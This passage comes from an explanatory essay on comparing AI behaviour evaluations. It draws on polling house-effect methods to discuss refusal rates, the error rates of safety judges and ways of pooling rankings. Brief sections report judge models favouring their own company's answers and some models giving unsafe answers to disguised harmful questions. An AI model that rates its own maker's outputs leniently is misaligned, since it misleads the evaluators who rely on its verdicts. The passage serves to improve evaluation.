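|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.3% | 12.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.7% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.9% | 23.6% |

DeepSeek refused least often, but Kimi gave the most unsafe answers because of the disguised questions. On the 538 undisguised questions, DeepSeek gave unsafe answers slightly more often than Kimi (3.4 against 1.9 percent), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The refusal column also relies on a keyword match. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's answers were safe but few contained a refusal phrase, so some of the safe answers may have been refusals in other words.

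Yang and colleagues also tested seven automated judges on the answers to the disguised questions. Their reference labels came mostly from stronger language models, with experts checking a sample. About 20 percent of the answers were unsafe. WildGuard flagged 23 percent of the unsafe answers and 3 percent of the safe ones, so by the misclassification formula it would report an unsafe rate of about 7 percent. PolyGuard flagged 43 percent of the unsafe answers and 69 percent of the safe ones, which gives about 64 percent. Because PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones, it would reverse the models' ranking if its error rates were the same for all four. In another study, WildGuard agreed with human coders on 96.3 percent of answers, but the only task was to identify refusals. Accuracy on that task does not show that a judge can recognise unsafe content, especially in another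 language.

One of the seven judges, Qwen3Guard, can also label an answer disputed. Counting disputed answers as unsafe instead of safe raised its sensitivity from 45 to 60 percent and its false-positive rate from 7 to 15 percent. If an evaluator doesn't report how disputed answers were counted, readers can't tell which pair of rates applies to the score.

### Judges that favour their own maker's models

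When a language model labels answers from several companies' models, it may rate its own company's more favourably. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested for this with 50 medical conversations, each missing the second half of the user's last message. A good answer would notice the gap or ask about it instead of giving confident advice. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50, and the four models then judged all 200 answers.

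A judge may often approve of its own company's answers because it approves of everything, or because its company's model is better. After accounting for both possibilities in a statistical model, Afrasyab found a remaining own-provider effect of +0.35 in log-odds (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.56), which would raise a 70 percent chance of approval to about 77 percent.

When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14 percent of its own answers overconfident, which placed it second, behind Claude and ahead of Grok. When only the other three companies' models judged its answers, the figure was 30 percent, and it fell to third, behind Grok. The change in rank is minor, because GPT-5.5 had led Grok by only one answer out of 50. The change in the rate is larger, but GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of all the models' answers. After adjusting for that leniency, the bias towards its own answers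 falls from 16 points to 11.

The sample is small, and the own-provider effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Afrasyab also compared the overall effect with every other way of pairing the four judges with the four models, but there are only 24 pairings, so the reported p-value of 0.04 is the lowest this test could give. With one model per company, the study cannot separate bias toward a judge's own company from bias toward its own writing style. GPT-5.5 ranked third when all four judges were used, and the order stayed the same whichever one Afrasyab left out, so the problem in this case was relying on GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

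On a subsample of 50 answers, one independent clinician approved 52 percent and another approved 70 percent, so the human coders did not settle what the approval rate should be. The four models approved between 66 and 84 percent. The models were clearly more lenient than the first clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second.

Claude was the judge in Anthropic's even-handedness test, and it scored itself below Grok and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists Gemini at 97 percent. This is evidence against strong favouritism but doesn't rule out a weaker kind, since another judge might have scored Claude lower still. When Anthropic had other models label a sample of the answers, the correlation between two Claude judges' scores was above 0.99, while the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5's was 0.86. Two models from one company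 may agree so closely because they interpret the instructions in the same way, whether or not that interpretation is right.

Anthropic notes that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise, and takes this as a sign that the models are more consistent than people. They may well be, but the models would also agree on pairs where they made the same error.

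### Labels that leave little to judge

For some labels, the choice of judge hardly matters. Multiple-choice answers need no judge, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the key. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), most of the eight judge models were nearly always right on 533 fact-related items. In the critic's re-run, the language model that replaced the Post's reporter agreed with nearly all the reporter's labels for 30-word answers. The kappa values below suggest that agreement is higher for plain refusals than for judgements of harm or balance.

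| Judges | Label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Seven safety judges (Jeon and colleagues) | Harmful or safe | 0.23 |
| Two clinicians (Afrasyab) | Suitably cautious or overconfident | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (Anthropic) | Even-handed or not | 0.55 |
| Four language models (Afrasyab) | Suitably cautious or overconfident | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B (Al Hasan and Biswas) | Over-refusal | 0.85 |
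| WildGuard and human consensus (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*) | Refusal or not | 0.93 |

The comparison is rough because kappa also depends on how common each label is. Most of Anthropic's pairs were even-handed, so 92 percent agreement gives only a moderate kappa.

Al Hasan and Biswas report a kappa of 1.000 for their two judges on XSTest, which would mean the judges never disagreed. But they also describe checking 50 XSTest answers on which the judges did disagree. The person who checked them reportedly sided with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times, which is impossible if all 50 were real disagreements. Their overall figure of 0.85 for over-refusal is safer to rely on.

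Evaluators can make labelling easier by forcing short or fixed answers, as the Post did with its 30-word limit, but they then measure how a model behaves under that restriction. They can also leave the answers long and ask the judge a narrower question than whether an answer is balanced, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did with their list of standard arguments.

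## Estimating an evaluator's house effect

The task, wording, context, questions and judge an evaluator chooses can each shift its scores, and outsiders can rarely measure every shift separately. Pollsters have the same problem with rival firms, whose sampling and weighting they cannot fully inspect, so they estimate the combined shift by comparing firms' published results with one another and with election results.

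### The same question from different pollsters

*In Search of House Effects* (Smith, 1978) compares answers to the same questions, put to the public by two American survey organisations at about the same time. In 33 comparisons the surveys were no more than five months apart. The answers differed significantly in 10 of these, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

Some of the 10 had other explanations. The General Social Survey found about 6 points less recalled support for Richard Nixon in the 1968 election than a University of Michigan survey did. The General Social Survey listed Hubert Humphrey first, while the Michigan survey listed Nixon first, and respondents are more likely to choose the first name. Support for more environmental spending was 13 points lower in a Roper poll of December 1973 than in the General Social Survey of March 1974. Energy was among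 the top domestic news stories on 15 days that December, during the oil embargo, and on one day in March. Smith concluded that house effects were "not a large and systemic problem".

The clearest house effect was in the share of people who answered "don't know". Roper recorded more such answers than the General Social Survey on all ten questions about public spending. When Smith excluded these answers, the average gap between the two surveys in the share answering "too little" fell from 4.6 to 3.2 points. To see why, suppose two pollsters each find that half of the people who give an opinion want more spending. The pollster with 4 percent "don't know" answers will report 48 percent support, and the one with 14 percent will report 43 percent.

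Refusals and hedged answers have the same effect on tests of language models. An evaluator can accept a model's first refusal or, like Brookings, press for an answer, just as an interviewer can accept the first "don't know" or press for an opinion. In Convovo's midterm test, GPT picked Democrats 97 percent of the time when refusals were excluded and 75 percent when they were counted. Two evaluators could therefore agree on which way a model leans when it answers and still publish very different scores. Reporting the refusal rate separately would let readers see this, but it would not remove every difference, as the 3.2 points left in Smith's comparison suggest.

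*The Importance of House Effects for Repeated Public Opinion Surveys* reports a later German experiment that found larger house effects under tighter control. Researchers hired two agencies to run the same telephone survey on energy policy in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Both agencies received identical questionnaires and instructions, and neither knew about the other. In all three years, respondents agreed with more statements when the northern agency interviewed them. In 2015, the averages were 14.2 of 41 statements for the northern agency and 12.7 for the southern agency. The largest gap on any yes-or-no question was nearly 19 points. The effect on unanswered questions, which was the clearest in Smith's study, was the least consistent here, with a significant difference only in 2015.

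In the northern agency's data, answers to related questions hardly correlated with each other, which may point to careless interviewing or answering. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect poor data from one agency rather than an ordinary difference in practice.

Both studies compared pollsters who used nearly the same questions. Evaluators of language models usually write their own, so their house effects have more possible sources and are probably larger.

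### Separating support, bias and chance

In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman (2005) estimated the house effects of five pollsters before the October 2004 Australian election. The polls measured support for the conservative Coalition against Labor, with votes for smaller parties allocated to one of the two.

If pollsters have no house effects, combining them is easy. Each poll's weight is its precision, which is high when its standard error is small:

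precision = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled estimate = (precision A × estimate A + precision B × estimate B) / (precision A + precision B)

In Jackman's example, pollster A interviews 1,400 people and puts the Coalition at 53 percent, while pollster B interviews 2,500 and puts it at 50 percent. The standard errors are 1.33 and 1.00 points, so the precisions are 0.56 and 1.00:

(0.56 × 53 + 1.00 × 50) / (0.56 + 1.00) = 51.1

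The pooled figure is closer to B's because B interviewed more people. The pooled margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 for A and 2.0 for B. But if both pollsters understate Coalition support by 3 points, the pooled figure does too, and its narrower margin of error makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

Jackman had good reason to suspect such biases. The 66 polls published between June and the election put the Coalition anywhere from 42 to 54 percent, a wider range than the results of 22 elections between 1949 and 2001. Differences between pollsters accounted for 41 percent of the variation, while a time trend alone accounted for about 1 percent.

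Jackman therefore used two equations:

poll result = true support on that day + house bias + sampling error

true support today = true support yesterday + small random change

The second equation is a random walk, which keeps support similar on neighbouring days. A poll on Monday therefore also provides evidence about Tuesday, and two pollsters can be compared even if they never interview on the same day. The number of interviews determines the typical size of the sampling error. If a pollster's results are consistently below those of others at about the same time, by more than sampling error would explain, the difference appears in the estimate of that pollster's house bias.

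### Why the election result is necessary

These equations have many solutions. Adding 3 points to true support on every day and subtracting 3 from every pollster's bias leaves all the predicted poll results unchanged:

(support + 3) + (bias − 3) = support + bias

More polls by the same firms would not help, because new polls would fit both solutions equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Polls can show that one firm's figures are 5 points below another's, but not which firm is closer to the truth.

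Jackman solved the problem by anchoring true support on election day to the Coalition's actual share, 52.74 percent. In the table, a negative bias means that a pollster understated Coalition support. The last column subtracts the average of the five estimates from each one, to show what an analyst would find by assuming instead that the biases average zero.

| Pollster | Usual method | Bias with the election as anchor (95% interval) | Bias if the average must be zero |
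|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 (−2.0 to 1.8) | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 (−2.8 to 0.6) | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 (−4.6 to −1.2) | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 (−6.6 to −3.2) | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Online | −5.7 (−7.3 to −4.2) | −2.8 |

Without the election result, Galaxy would have appeared the most biased of the five pollsters, when it was actually the most accurate. Newspoll would have appeared unbiased. The estimate of Coalition support on election day would have been just under 50 percent, suggesting a narrow Labor lead in an election the Coalition won comfortably. The differences between pollsters are the same in both columns because leaving out the election result shifts every pollster's estimated bias by the same amount.

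A house effect also depends on what the pollster reports. Newspoll's estimated bias was −1.4 points on voters' first choices, about half its bias on the two-party figure, which reallocates votes for smaller parties. Both figures came from the same interviews, so part of the larger bias probably came from how Newspoll allocated those votes. An evaluator likewise needs separate house effects for refusal rates and political slant, even if both are measured from the same answers.

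One organisation can also have several house effects because it collects data in more than one way. In an analysis of the 2007 Australian election, Jackman estimated that Morgan's face-to-face polls overstated Labor's support by 2.7 points and its telephone polls by only 0.8. *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017) repeated the analysis and obtained nearly the same results. An evaluator that tests some models in apps and others through an API should likewise count as two houses.

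### Estimates without an election

Forecasters need house effects before the election, when they have no result to measure the polls against. They can assume that the pollsters' biases average zero, as Jackman did in a pre-election version of the analysis, but he later found this assumption to be wrong. *Bayesian Aggregation*, a website that tracks polls for Australia's 2028 election, sets the median house effect to zero so that one extreme pollster cannot move the zero point far, a choice it describes as "somewhat ad hoc". Australian polls overstated Labor's support in 2019 and understated it in 2025, and setting the median to zero would not have corrected either error.

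Forecasters can also subtract each pollster's past bias, but this fails if the bias changes. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) found that American state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 but have leaned Democratic since 2014. A correction based on the earlier elections would have made the later polls less accurate. The method also can't be applied to new pollsters, because they have no past results.

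A third option is a prior, a probability distribution that the analyst chooses before looking at the data. In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) describe their forecast for The Economist, which adjusts for house effects by giving each pollster's effect a prior centred on zero. The estimate for a firm with few polls therefore stays close to zero unless its results are extreme, which prevents analysts from reading too much into one unusual poll. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*, an account of a forecast for the 2024 election, describes a similar adjustment.

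The Economist's forecast also used a substitute for the election result, a prediction based on economic conditions, presidential approval and past elections. But that prediction can be wrong. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, warn that polls from a single campaign cannot reveal an error they all share, so a forecast may miss it. In 2016, for example, polls in several key states understated support for one candidate.

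Someone comparing evaluators of language models could use all three options, but with less information. No past result shows how far each evaluator was from the truth, and no indicator like economic growth independently predicts how far left a chatbot leans. The remaining option is to assume that house effects average zero or are probably small, which places the truth near the middle of whichever evaluators publish.

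### Linking two evaluators through a shared model

Even without an anchor, an analyst can compare models that different evaluators tested, as long as the evaluators have at least one model in common. In the invented example below, a higher score means a larger share of left-leaning answers. Evaluator X tested models B and C, and evaluator Y tested A and B.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
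| Evaluator X | Not tested | 20 | 30 |
| Evaluator Y | 40 | 50 | Not tested |
| Plain average | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Adjusted to X's scale | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Adjusted to Y's scale | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| House effects average zero | 25 | 35 | 45 |

The plain averages put A first, B second and C last. But Y scored B 30 points higher than X did. If that gap is a house effect, Y would also score A and C 30 points higher than X would. In that case, C comes first and A last on either evaluator's scale, and A came first in the plain averages only because Y, which gives higher scores, tested it.

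The last three rows put the models in the same order, with 10 points between neighbouring models, but the levels differ between rows because the identification problem remains. An analyst needs only links between evaluators to order the models, but needs an anchor to say how far left any model leans or whether it passes a fixed mark.

Indirect comparisons are less precise than direct ones. The 20-point gap between A and C depends on four scores:

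A − C = (40 − 50) + (20 − 30) = −20

If each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the gap between the two models has a standard error of 10, compared with about 7 if one evaluator had tested both. Each further link in a chain of evaluators adds two more scores and their errors. If two groups of evaluators have no model in common, even indirectly, raising all of one group's scores by any amount fits the data equally well, so the data can't be used to compare models in one group with those in the other.

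### When the shared model misleads

The calculation assumes that Y's method raises every model's score by the same amount. Suppose instead that Y's house effect is only 5 points, but its word limit makes B in particular look one-sided and adds 25 points to B's score. A would then score 35 on X's scale and rank first. The four published scores would be the same, so nobody could detect the mistake from them.

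A second shared model would provide a check. If Y scored B 30 points higher than X did but scored another shared model only 5 points higher, the 25-point difference would have to come from interaction or noise. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) used this kind of double difference to test whether AI judges treat models from their own company differently. Replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' average trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to OpenAI's GPT models. These shifts are small, but an evaluator that uses a Claude judge should still not rely on a Claude model as its only link to another evaluator.

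Polling is a close parallel, because each pollster reports figures for several parties and may overstate one while understating another. *Preelectoral Polls Variability* (De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli, 2022) estimates a separate house effect for each Italian pollster and party. One firm, SWG, put the Lega Nord higher and Silvio Berlusconi's party lower than its rivals did in all three elections studied. House effects were larger in 2008 and 2013, when new parties had appeared, probably because pollsters often weight their samples by past votes, which are little help with a new party. The researchers did not anchor their estimates to the election results, and they accepted that their estimate of each party's support includes any bias common to all the pollsters.

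De Stefano and colleagues could estimate so many effects because they had repeated polls, 89 from 14 firms for the 2013 election. Evaluators of language models often publish one score per model, so what remains after subtracting the model and house effects is a mixture of interaction and noise. An analyst can separate the two only by knowing the size of the noise. For example, if the remainders have a standard deviation of 8 points and the sampling error is 5, the interaction has a standard deviation of about √(8² − 5²) = 6.2 points. Pollsters publish sample sizes, which let anyone calculate a minimum sampling error. Evaluators would have to publish the number of questions and repeats, and preferably the answer to each question.

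Averages can also hide an interaction that shows up in individual results. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) had an AI judge assess submissions under different adjudication methods and with different software around the model. The interaction between method and software accounted for 0.0 percent of the variation in average odds, yet the combination affected which individual submissions received a different ruling. Similarly, two evaluators might agree on a model's total while disagreeing about many of its answers, in which case their agreement would be a poor guide to how they would score a different model.

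### Changes of version and of method

Jackman's second equation treats public opinion as a random walk that changes a little every day. A random walk describes a new model release poorly, so an analyst should treat each version as a separate model. If Y tested a newer version of B than X did, any change between the versions would also distort A's adjusted score, even though A itself had not changed.

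An evaluator's methods can change too. Jackman contacted all five pollsters to confirm that their procedures had stayed the same throughout the campaign. *Bayesian Aggregation* starts a new series when a pollster changes its method, and tests for unannounced changes by comparing the pollster's recent polls with its earlier pattern. A new system prompt or a new judge version would be a reason to start a new series for an evaluator.

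### Different scales

Some evaluators spread models further apart than others do, and subtracting a fixed number cannot correct for that. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that AI judges of job applications differed in how widely they spread their scores as well as in how strict they were. A gap of 5 points from one judge therefore did not mean the same as a gap of 5 points from another. An analyst can allow for this by giving each evaluator a slope:

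score(i, j) = house effect(j) + slope(j) × level(i) + noise(i, j)

Suppose evaluator X gives two shared models 20 and 30, and evaluator Y gives them 40 and 60. Y's scores are twice X's, a slope of 2, so a third model that scores 80 with Y would score 40 with X. Subtracting the average gap of 25 points would give it 55. Judges that miss some refusals and raise some false alarms produce slopes like this. Estimating a slope requires at least two shared models with clearly different scores, and a third to check the result.

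Percentages cause a further problem because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. The Washington Post's test and the critic's version without a system prompt show this. They used the same questions and shared two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column divides each model's odds of a left-only answer in the Post's test by its odds in the critic's version.

| Shared model | The Post | The critic, no system prompt | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
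|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% | 46 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 9.3% | 34 | 7.4 |

Measured in percentage points, the two links differ by 12, and both would give Gemini, which had 7 percent in the Post's test, an impossible negative share on the critic's scale. The links are nearly equal as odds ratios. If we divide the odds for the other models the Post tested by about 7.6, we would expect that, without a system prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro would give left-only answers 23 percent of the time and Gemini about 1 percent. Anyone with access to the same model versions could check these predictions.

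The close agreement is partly luck. The Post had only 30 answers per model, so the true ratios could differ by a factor of three or more. When the critic repeated the Post's method, Claude's share was 38 percent instead of 43, which would lower its ratio to about 6. The example supports working in odds when scores are near zero, but two links are too few to show that the Post's prompt affected all six models equally.

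### Candidates for an anchor

An election works as an anchor because it measures nearly the same thing as the final polls, the pollsters do not control the result, and almost everyone accepts it. Some tests of language models have a similar anchor. For example, a question about a polling place's opening hours has a correct answer, so others can measure an evaluator's errors in grading a chatbot's response. Political balance has no such answer key, and each available substitute covers only part of the problem.

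One substitute is a frozen open-weight model, an unchanged copy that every evaluator could test for years with the same settings. Three such models with low, middling and high scores would give all the evaluators common reference points and allow an estimate of each one's slope. Repeated tests would also reveal changes in an evaluator's method. The zero point would still be arbitrary, so an evaluator could report that a new chatbot leans 10 points further left than a frozen model, but not whether either is neutral.

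Frozen models may also react to a test differently from the commercial models most readers care about. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, changing the political terms made open-weight models switch sides about four times as often as closed ones. If one evaluator used loaded terms and another did not, linking their results through open-weight models alone could overstate the house effect on commercial chatbots.

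Evaluators could also have their judges label a shared set of answers that people had already labelled. This would measure each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate against the human labels, which would be close to a ground truth for plain refusals. For slant, the human labels would also reflect the labellers' own views of what counts as balanced. Because the answers would be fixed, the exercise could not detect how task, wording or system prompt affects what a model writes.

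A large panel of users, such as the one in the Dartmouth and Stanford survey, is the closest equivalent to an electorate. Its members are independent of the evaluators, and the "neither side" option gives the scale a natural zero. A representative panel provides an anchor for measuring how slanted answers look to the public, but its ratings cannot establish whether an answer is accurate or fair. The zero also depends on the panel's mix of parties, and the scores still include the prompt's effect.

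Parties' recorded votes could provide a common scale within one country, as in the studies that compared models with Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties. A model's position between two parties is easier to interpret than its distance from a frozen model. But someone still has to decide which point on the scale is neutral, and the midpoint between parties moves when a party changes its policies.

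The election result showed Jackman that Galaxy was right and that most other pollsters were wrong in the same direction, which none of these substitutes can do. Frozen models and shared answers can show how far apart two evaluators are, and a panel can show which is closer to public perception. But if every evaluator overstates how one-sided chatbots are in ordinary use, because all of them use artificial prompts, these substitutes might not reveal it.

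### What researchers have fitted so far

No published study appears to have fitted a model of this kind to the organisations that rank language models by behaviour. The nearest work estimates the effects of AI judges within a single research project. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five judges score the same models' answers and estimated how far each judge's scores were above or below the others'. These offsets accounted for over 94 percent of the variance on one benchmark when a single judge scored a single answer to each prompt. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) split the variation in seven language models' ratings of texts into a part due to the text, a part due to the company behind the rating model, and a remainder. It used the raw scores because standardising them would have removed the differences in level it was designed to measure.

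Both projects had every judge score the same material, which makes the offsets easy to estimate. Results from separate organisations rarely overlap this much. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly on standard benchmarks. Of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party. More than one organisation reported results for the same measure in 181 cases, and those results differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of them.

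Reuel and colleagues flag these disagreements but do not estimate house effects, and their 5 percent threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the 94 may be due to chance. Their system does identify when different names, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", refer to the same model. Rankings of behaviour also need careful model matching, because they often cover the same few brands but not the same versions. For example, the Post tested GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, while Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. Both published figures for OpenAI and xAI, but they had no model in common that could link their results.

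## Combining the results of several evaluators

The uncertainty of a pooled estimate should cover differences between evaluators as well as chance. The closest working examples come from tests of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using scores for only about a fifth of the possible combinations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) pools nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools for multi-step tasks. Here the benchmarks correspond to evaluators, and the "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools, resembles an evaluator's choice of context.

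### From separate tables to one estimate

An analyst first groups tests by the behaviour they measure. Two tests of how often models refuse harmless requests can go in the same group, but the ADL's index and Anthropic's even-handedness score belong in different groups.

Results within a group need a common scale on which higher figures mean more of the same behaviour, so the analyst reverses a score for balance before combining it with a score for slant. Where human labels exist, the analyst also corrects for judging errors at this stage. Percentages work better when converted to log-odds. However, a model that never gives a left-only answer has no finite log-odds, so fitting the counts themselves is safer, as Hardy and colleagues did with the success or failure of each task.

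Ho and colleagues also gave each benchmark its own slope, since some tests spread the models further apart than others:

expected score = S-curve of [slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)]

The S-curve keeps every score between 0 and 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Capability and difficulty share a scale whose zero point is arbitrary and is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

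Different tests can be linked through models that took more than one of them, matched by exact version. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and in the agent study, nine models took all nine benchmarks. When tests have no models in common, statistical software will still produce a comparison, but Hardy and colleagues warn that it rests on the analyst's assumptions and not on data, so it is better to leave it out.

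The analyst can now fit the score equation to the whole group, with log-odds in place of scores. Noise enters through the number of answers behind each score. Partial pooling pulls uncertain house effects towards zero, as The Economist's election forecast did for pollsters with few polls:

estimated effect = raw effect × spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is the typical size of house effects across evaluators, which the analyst estimates from the data. Suppose the spread is 10 points and one evaluator's scores are 15 points above everyone else's. The estimated house effect is 12 points if that difference has a standard error of 5 points, but only 3 points if the standard error is 20.

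The result should give, for each pair of models, the probability that one beats the other, because a single rank hides how close the models are. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) calculates the probability that one method beats another from a joint fit of this kind, which accounts for errors the two estimates share. In the agent study, many pairs of neighbouring models had a probability near one half of being in the published order, but a numbered table would present that order as a finding.

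### Why the largest test should not dominate

Jackman weighted polls by precision, so a poll with a fifth of the standard error got 25 times the weight. That is right if the polls differ only by chance. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses the same weights to combine estimates from repeated resamples of benchmark questions, where chance is indeed the main difference. Separate evaluators would still disagree if each of them asked an unlimited number of questions. The size of that remaining disagreement, squared, is the between-evaluator variance, and it belongs in the weight:

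weight = 1 / (sampling error² + between-evaluator spread²)

The spread includes house effects and interactions for a model's level, but only interactions for the gap between two models.

Suppose a large test puts model A 4 points ahead of model B, with a standard error of 1 point, and a small test puts A 20 points ahead, with a standard error of 5 points. The table shows the pooled lead for three sizes of spread. The last column gives the chance that another evaluator would also find A ahead, using a test large enough to make sampling error negligible.

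| Between-evaluator spread | Weight of large test ÷ weight of small | A's pooled lead | Standard error | Chance that A leads on average | Chance that a new evaluator finds A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4.6 | 1.0 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 93% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 93% | 81% |

With a spread of 10 points, the large test counts for only 1.24 times as much as the small one. Even an unlimited number of questions on the large test would raise that only to 1.25. A spread of zero is hard to believe because the two results are 16 points apart, and sampling error would typically separate them by about 5. Taken at face value, the 16-point gap implies a spread of about 11.

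Two results are far too few to estimate the spread between evaluators, and even five give only a rough estimate. If five evaluators' results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29. An analyst with so few evaluators should show the pooled result for several values of the standard deviation, as the table does.

In their agent study, Hardy and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models averaged over scaffolds. A ranking can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable with one setup and still be weak evidence about the models. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10, and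 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Ranks can also be reported as intervals. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues that intervals for ranks are more useful than intervals for scores, though it covers only one benchmark at a time. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, extend the idea to a model's rank on a task that nobody has run yet. The same reasoning applies to evaluators. If a sixth evaluator resembles the first five, its result is equally likely to fall in any of six positions among them, so it has a one-in-three chance of being the highest or the lowest. After a 5 percent allowance for errors in each evaluator's own ranking, the full range of a model's ranks from five evaluators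 is guaranteed to contain its rank from a sixth with a probability of only about 62 percent. A 90 percent guarantee would take 39 evaluators. The fitted model can give narrower intervals, but only by assuming more about how evaluators vary.

The reliability of the intervals also depends on how an analyst calculates them. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals from resampling the data, a common shortcut, contained the true ranks only 66 percent of the time when some models were tied. Intervals built from tests of each pair of models did so 98 percent of the time.

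### Errors that evaluators share

The weights above assume that one evaluator's error says nothing about another's. Evaluators often borrow from each other, however. The Post reused the Dartmouth and Stanford questions, and Brookings copied its instruction from an earlier study. Many evaluators also use judges from the same few companies. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then n evaluators are worth fewer independent ones:

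effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five evaluators whose results have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation never raises this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Shared errors are also hard to detect, because they make evaluators agree. Suppose each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is 0.5. The average of five evaluators then has a standard error of 7.7 points. But the five results would typically have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, and an analyst who assumed the errors were independent would report a standard error of 3.2.

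Panels of AI judges provide some evidence on the size of ρ, because researchers can compare their labels with people's. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with such a panel. Three small models from different companies agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on three question-answering datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Some of the panel's advantage in agreement came from GPT-4's instructions, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on one dataset from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76.

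Combining models from different companies helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested for this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

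Many of the items were ambiguous, which might explain some of the shared errors. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies.

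The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on similar items. The panel was equivalent to about two independent votes at matching the majority label. It reproduced the shares of people who chose each label as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did, and the variety of its errors resembled that of 4.2 to 6.5 people. Rating online comments for toxicity is closer to the labelling in behavioural tests, and on a set of comments that people had rated, a different panel of 32 scored 1.7, 1.5 and 2.8 on the same three measures.

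An analyst can't simply put any of these correlations into the formula for evaluators, because the judges in a panel label identical text under identical instructions. Evaluators who write their own questions and prompts probably share fewer errors, unless they also share a judge or a question list. Until someone measures the correlation between evaluators, an analyst can only show how the answer depends on it. Five evaluators count as 2.3 independent evaluators if ρ is 0.3, and as 1.5 if it is 0.6.

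### Do the tests belong together?

The average of a forced-choice vote and an essay may describe neither. Grouping deals with the obvious mismatches, and the fitted interactions can reveal others. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If Grok consistently scored above prediction on forced-choice tests and below it on writing tests, an analyst would have good reason to split a group that contained both.

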